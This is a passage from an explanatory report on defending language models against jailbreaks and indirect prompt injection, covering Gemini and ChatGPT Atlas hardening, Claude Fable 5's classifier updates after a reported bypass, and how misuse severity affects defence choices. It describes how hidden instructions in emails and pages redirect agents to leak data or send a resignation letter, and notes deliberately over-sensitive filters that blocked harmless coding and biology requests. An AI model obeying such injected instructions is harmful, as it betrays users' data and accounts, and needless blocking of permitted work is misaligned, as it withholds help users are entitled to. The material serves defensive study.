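The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The last design uses 40 times less than the second, which is the paper's headline figure, and about 29 times less than the first. Its refusal rate is also low compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the original design's rate was already 0.073% in this comparison.

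The evidence of better protection is weaker because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the original design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours, compared with four for the original. Testers in the reward programme also found none for the third design, but experts outside it succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out success by a more determined group.

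### Instructions hidden in documents

Indirect prompt injection puts an innocent user at risk, because the model may have access to that user's email, files or bank account. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested its Gemini models with programs that search for hidden instructions that make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. Against Gemini 2.0 without added defences, at least one of three programs succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

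Google used these programs to produce training data for Gemini 2.5. The programs generated attacks that fooled the model, and the researchers paired each attack with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instruction. Training on these pairs did not noticeably reduce the model's general abilities.

Defences tested only on fixed sets of attacks can seem much stronger than they are. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When adaptive attack programs could search for new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest one succeeded 53.6% of the time with an email tool that had appeared in the training data and 94.6% of the time with a calendar tool that had not.

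The training still lowered success rates by an average of 47 percentage points across the three programs and both tools, and the weakest program's rate with the calendar tool fell from 98.6% to zero. But a much simpler defence, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information, did more against the strongest program. It held that program's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% when combined with the trained Gemini 2.5. Such a warning can get in the way when a user does want the model to share something. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works better in their simple test scenarios than against more complex attacks. They tested the models without the other safeguards in Google's products, and recommend using several layers of defence.

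OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, to train a language model to attack the agent. This attacker can try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the attack before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first.

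In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that currently succeed, and uses those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It can also imitate techniques from real attacks and put them through the same process. The company gives no attack success rates from before and after this training, so readers can't tell from its account how much protection the process adds. It expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

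Newer models keep doing better on standard tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

### Updating safeguards after release

By 2026 the leading developers were combining simulated attacks, monitoring and fast updates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that tested all three. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

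Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company says that the technique had not exposed any of the model's uniquely dangerous abilities, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Like Peng and colleagues' tests on jailbreaks of the same type, the 99% figure measures performance against a known technique, and it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

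Anthropic also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may then reach only harmless material. This lets developers prepare for new attacks without predicting how they will work.

Such a margin is easier to accept when false positives do less harm. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Under the rule for setting a spam filter's cut-off, if a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal, the classifier should block requests whose odds of being dangerous are above 1 in 10,000. If passing a request to a weaker model does only a fifth as much harm as refusing it, the cut-off falls to 1 in 50,000.

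Users still noticed the filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, but describes the filters as quite sensitive. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85%. A developer can learn from false positives, which are common and rarely do lasting harm, even when learning from successful attacks would be too dangerous.

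Developers also match the safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same model released with two levels of protection. The version for general use has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are all much less capable than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of the two Opus models.

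For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and it has extended its monitoring to catch misuse that spans several conversations. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI attributes Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques. It also says that internal and external testers look for jailbreaks, which the company then fixes.

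To decide which fixes are most urgent, Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. It rates each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. According to SecurityBrief UK, the total score sets a minimum rating that reviewers can raise. For the most severe cases, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

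### How severity changes the choice

Frequent, low-harm misuse meets most of the conditions for relying on retraining. The provider can inspect requests and answers without waiting for a complaint, whereas a bank often has to wait for one. Repeated misuse supplies examples, and Sangfor's experience suggests that developers can update a classifier within a day of confirming them. Developers can retrain the same guardrail to detect gambling one week and a new style of jailbreak the next, so they can redirect their effort more easily than spam-filter developers could when spammers switched from text to images.

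Retraining after attacks works only if the attacks are survivable, and rare, severe misuse fails that condition. Suppose a jailbreak for a minor rule succeeds 100 times an hour, and each success does 1 unit of harm. Updating the guardrail after 10 hours instead of 20 cuts the harm from 2,000 units to 1,000. Now suppose a single success in a dangerous domain does a million units of harm and happens in the first hour. The faster update prevents none of that harm, whereas a safeguard that had already reduced the chance of that success from 10% to 1% would have prevented 90,000 units on average.

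Severe misuse also produces few examples to learn from, and a user who finds a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic's written rules and paid testers make sense here because they supply examples before a real attacker does. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may not be enough when one answer can directly cause substantial harm.

Some projects that could cause severe harm take many answers, however, which gives monitoring a chance to interrupt them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a project with several steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are no longer independent, because it works at nearly every one, which is why developers worry about universal jailbreaks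 most. Even then, a provider that notices the jailbreak and updates its safeguards within a day may cut off an attacker who needs weeks of answers, though not one who needs only a single answer.

Nobody has compared the two approaches directly in a dangerous domain. Such a test would give two teams the same computing budget, provide one with written rules and simulated attacks and the other with newly observed jailbreaks, and let attackers adapt to both. Rapid Response and Constitutional Classifiers can also be used together, since developers can add a newly observed jailbreak to the simulated training data as another style of attack.

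Prompt injection falls between the two extremes. A provider can survive the theft of one document and learn from it, but the owner can't make the document secret again. Here developers can limit the harm a successful attack does, as well as make success less likely. OpenAI designed its browser agent to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as purchases. It also advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts when the task allows, which prevents an injected instruction from making the agent send, for example, a resignation letter from a user's email.
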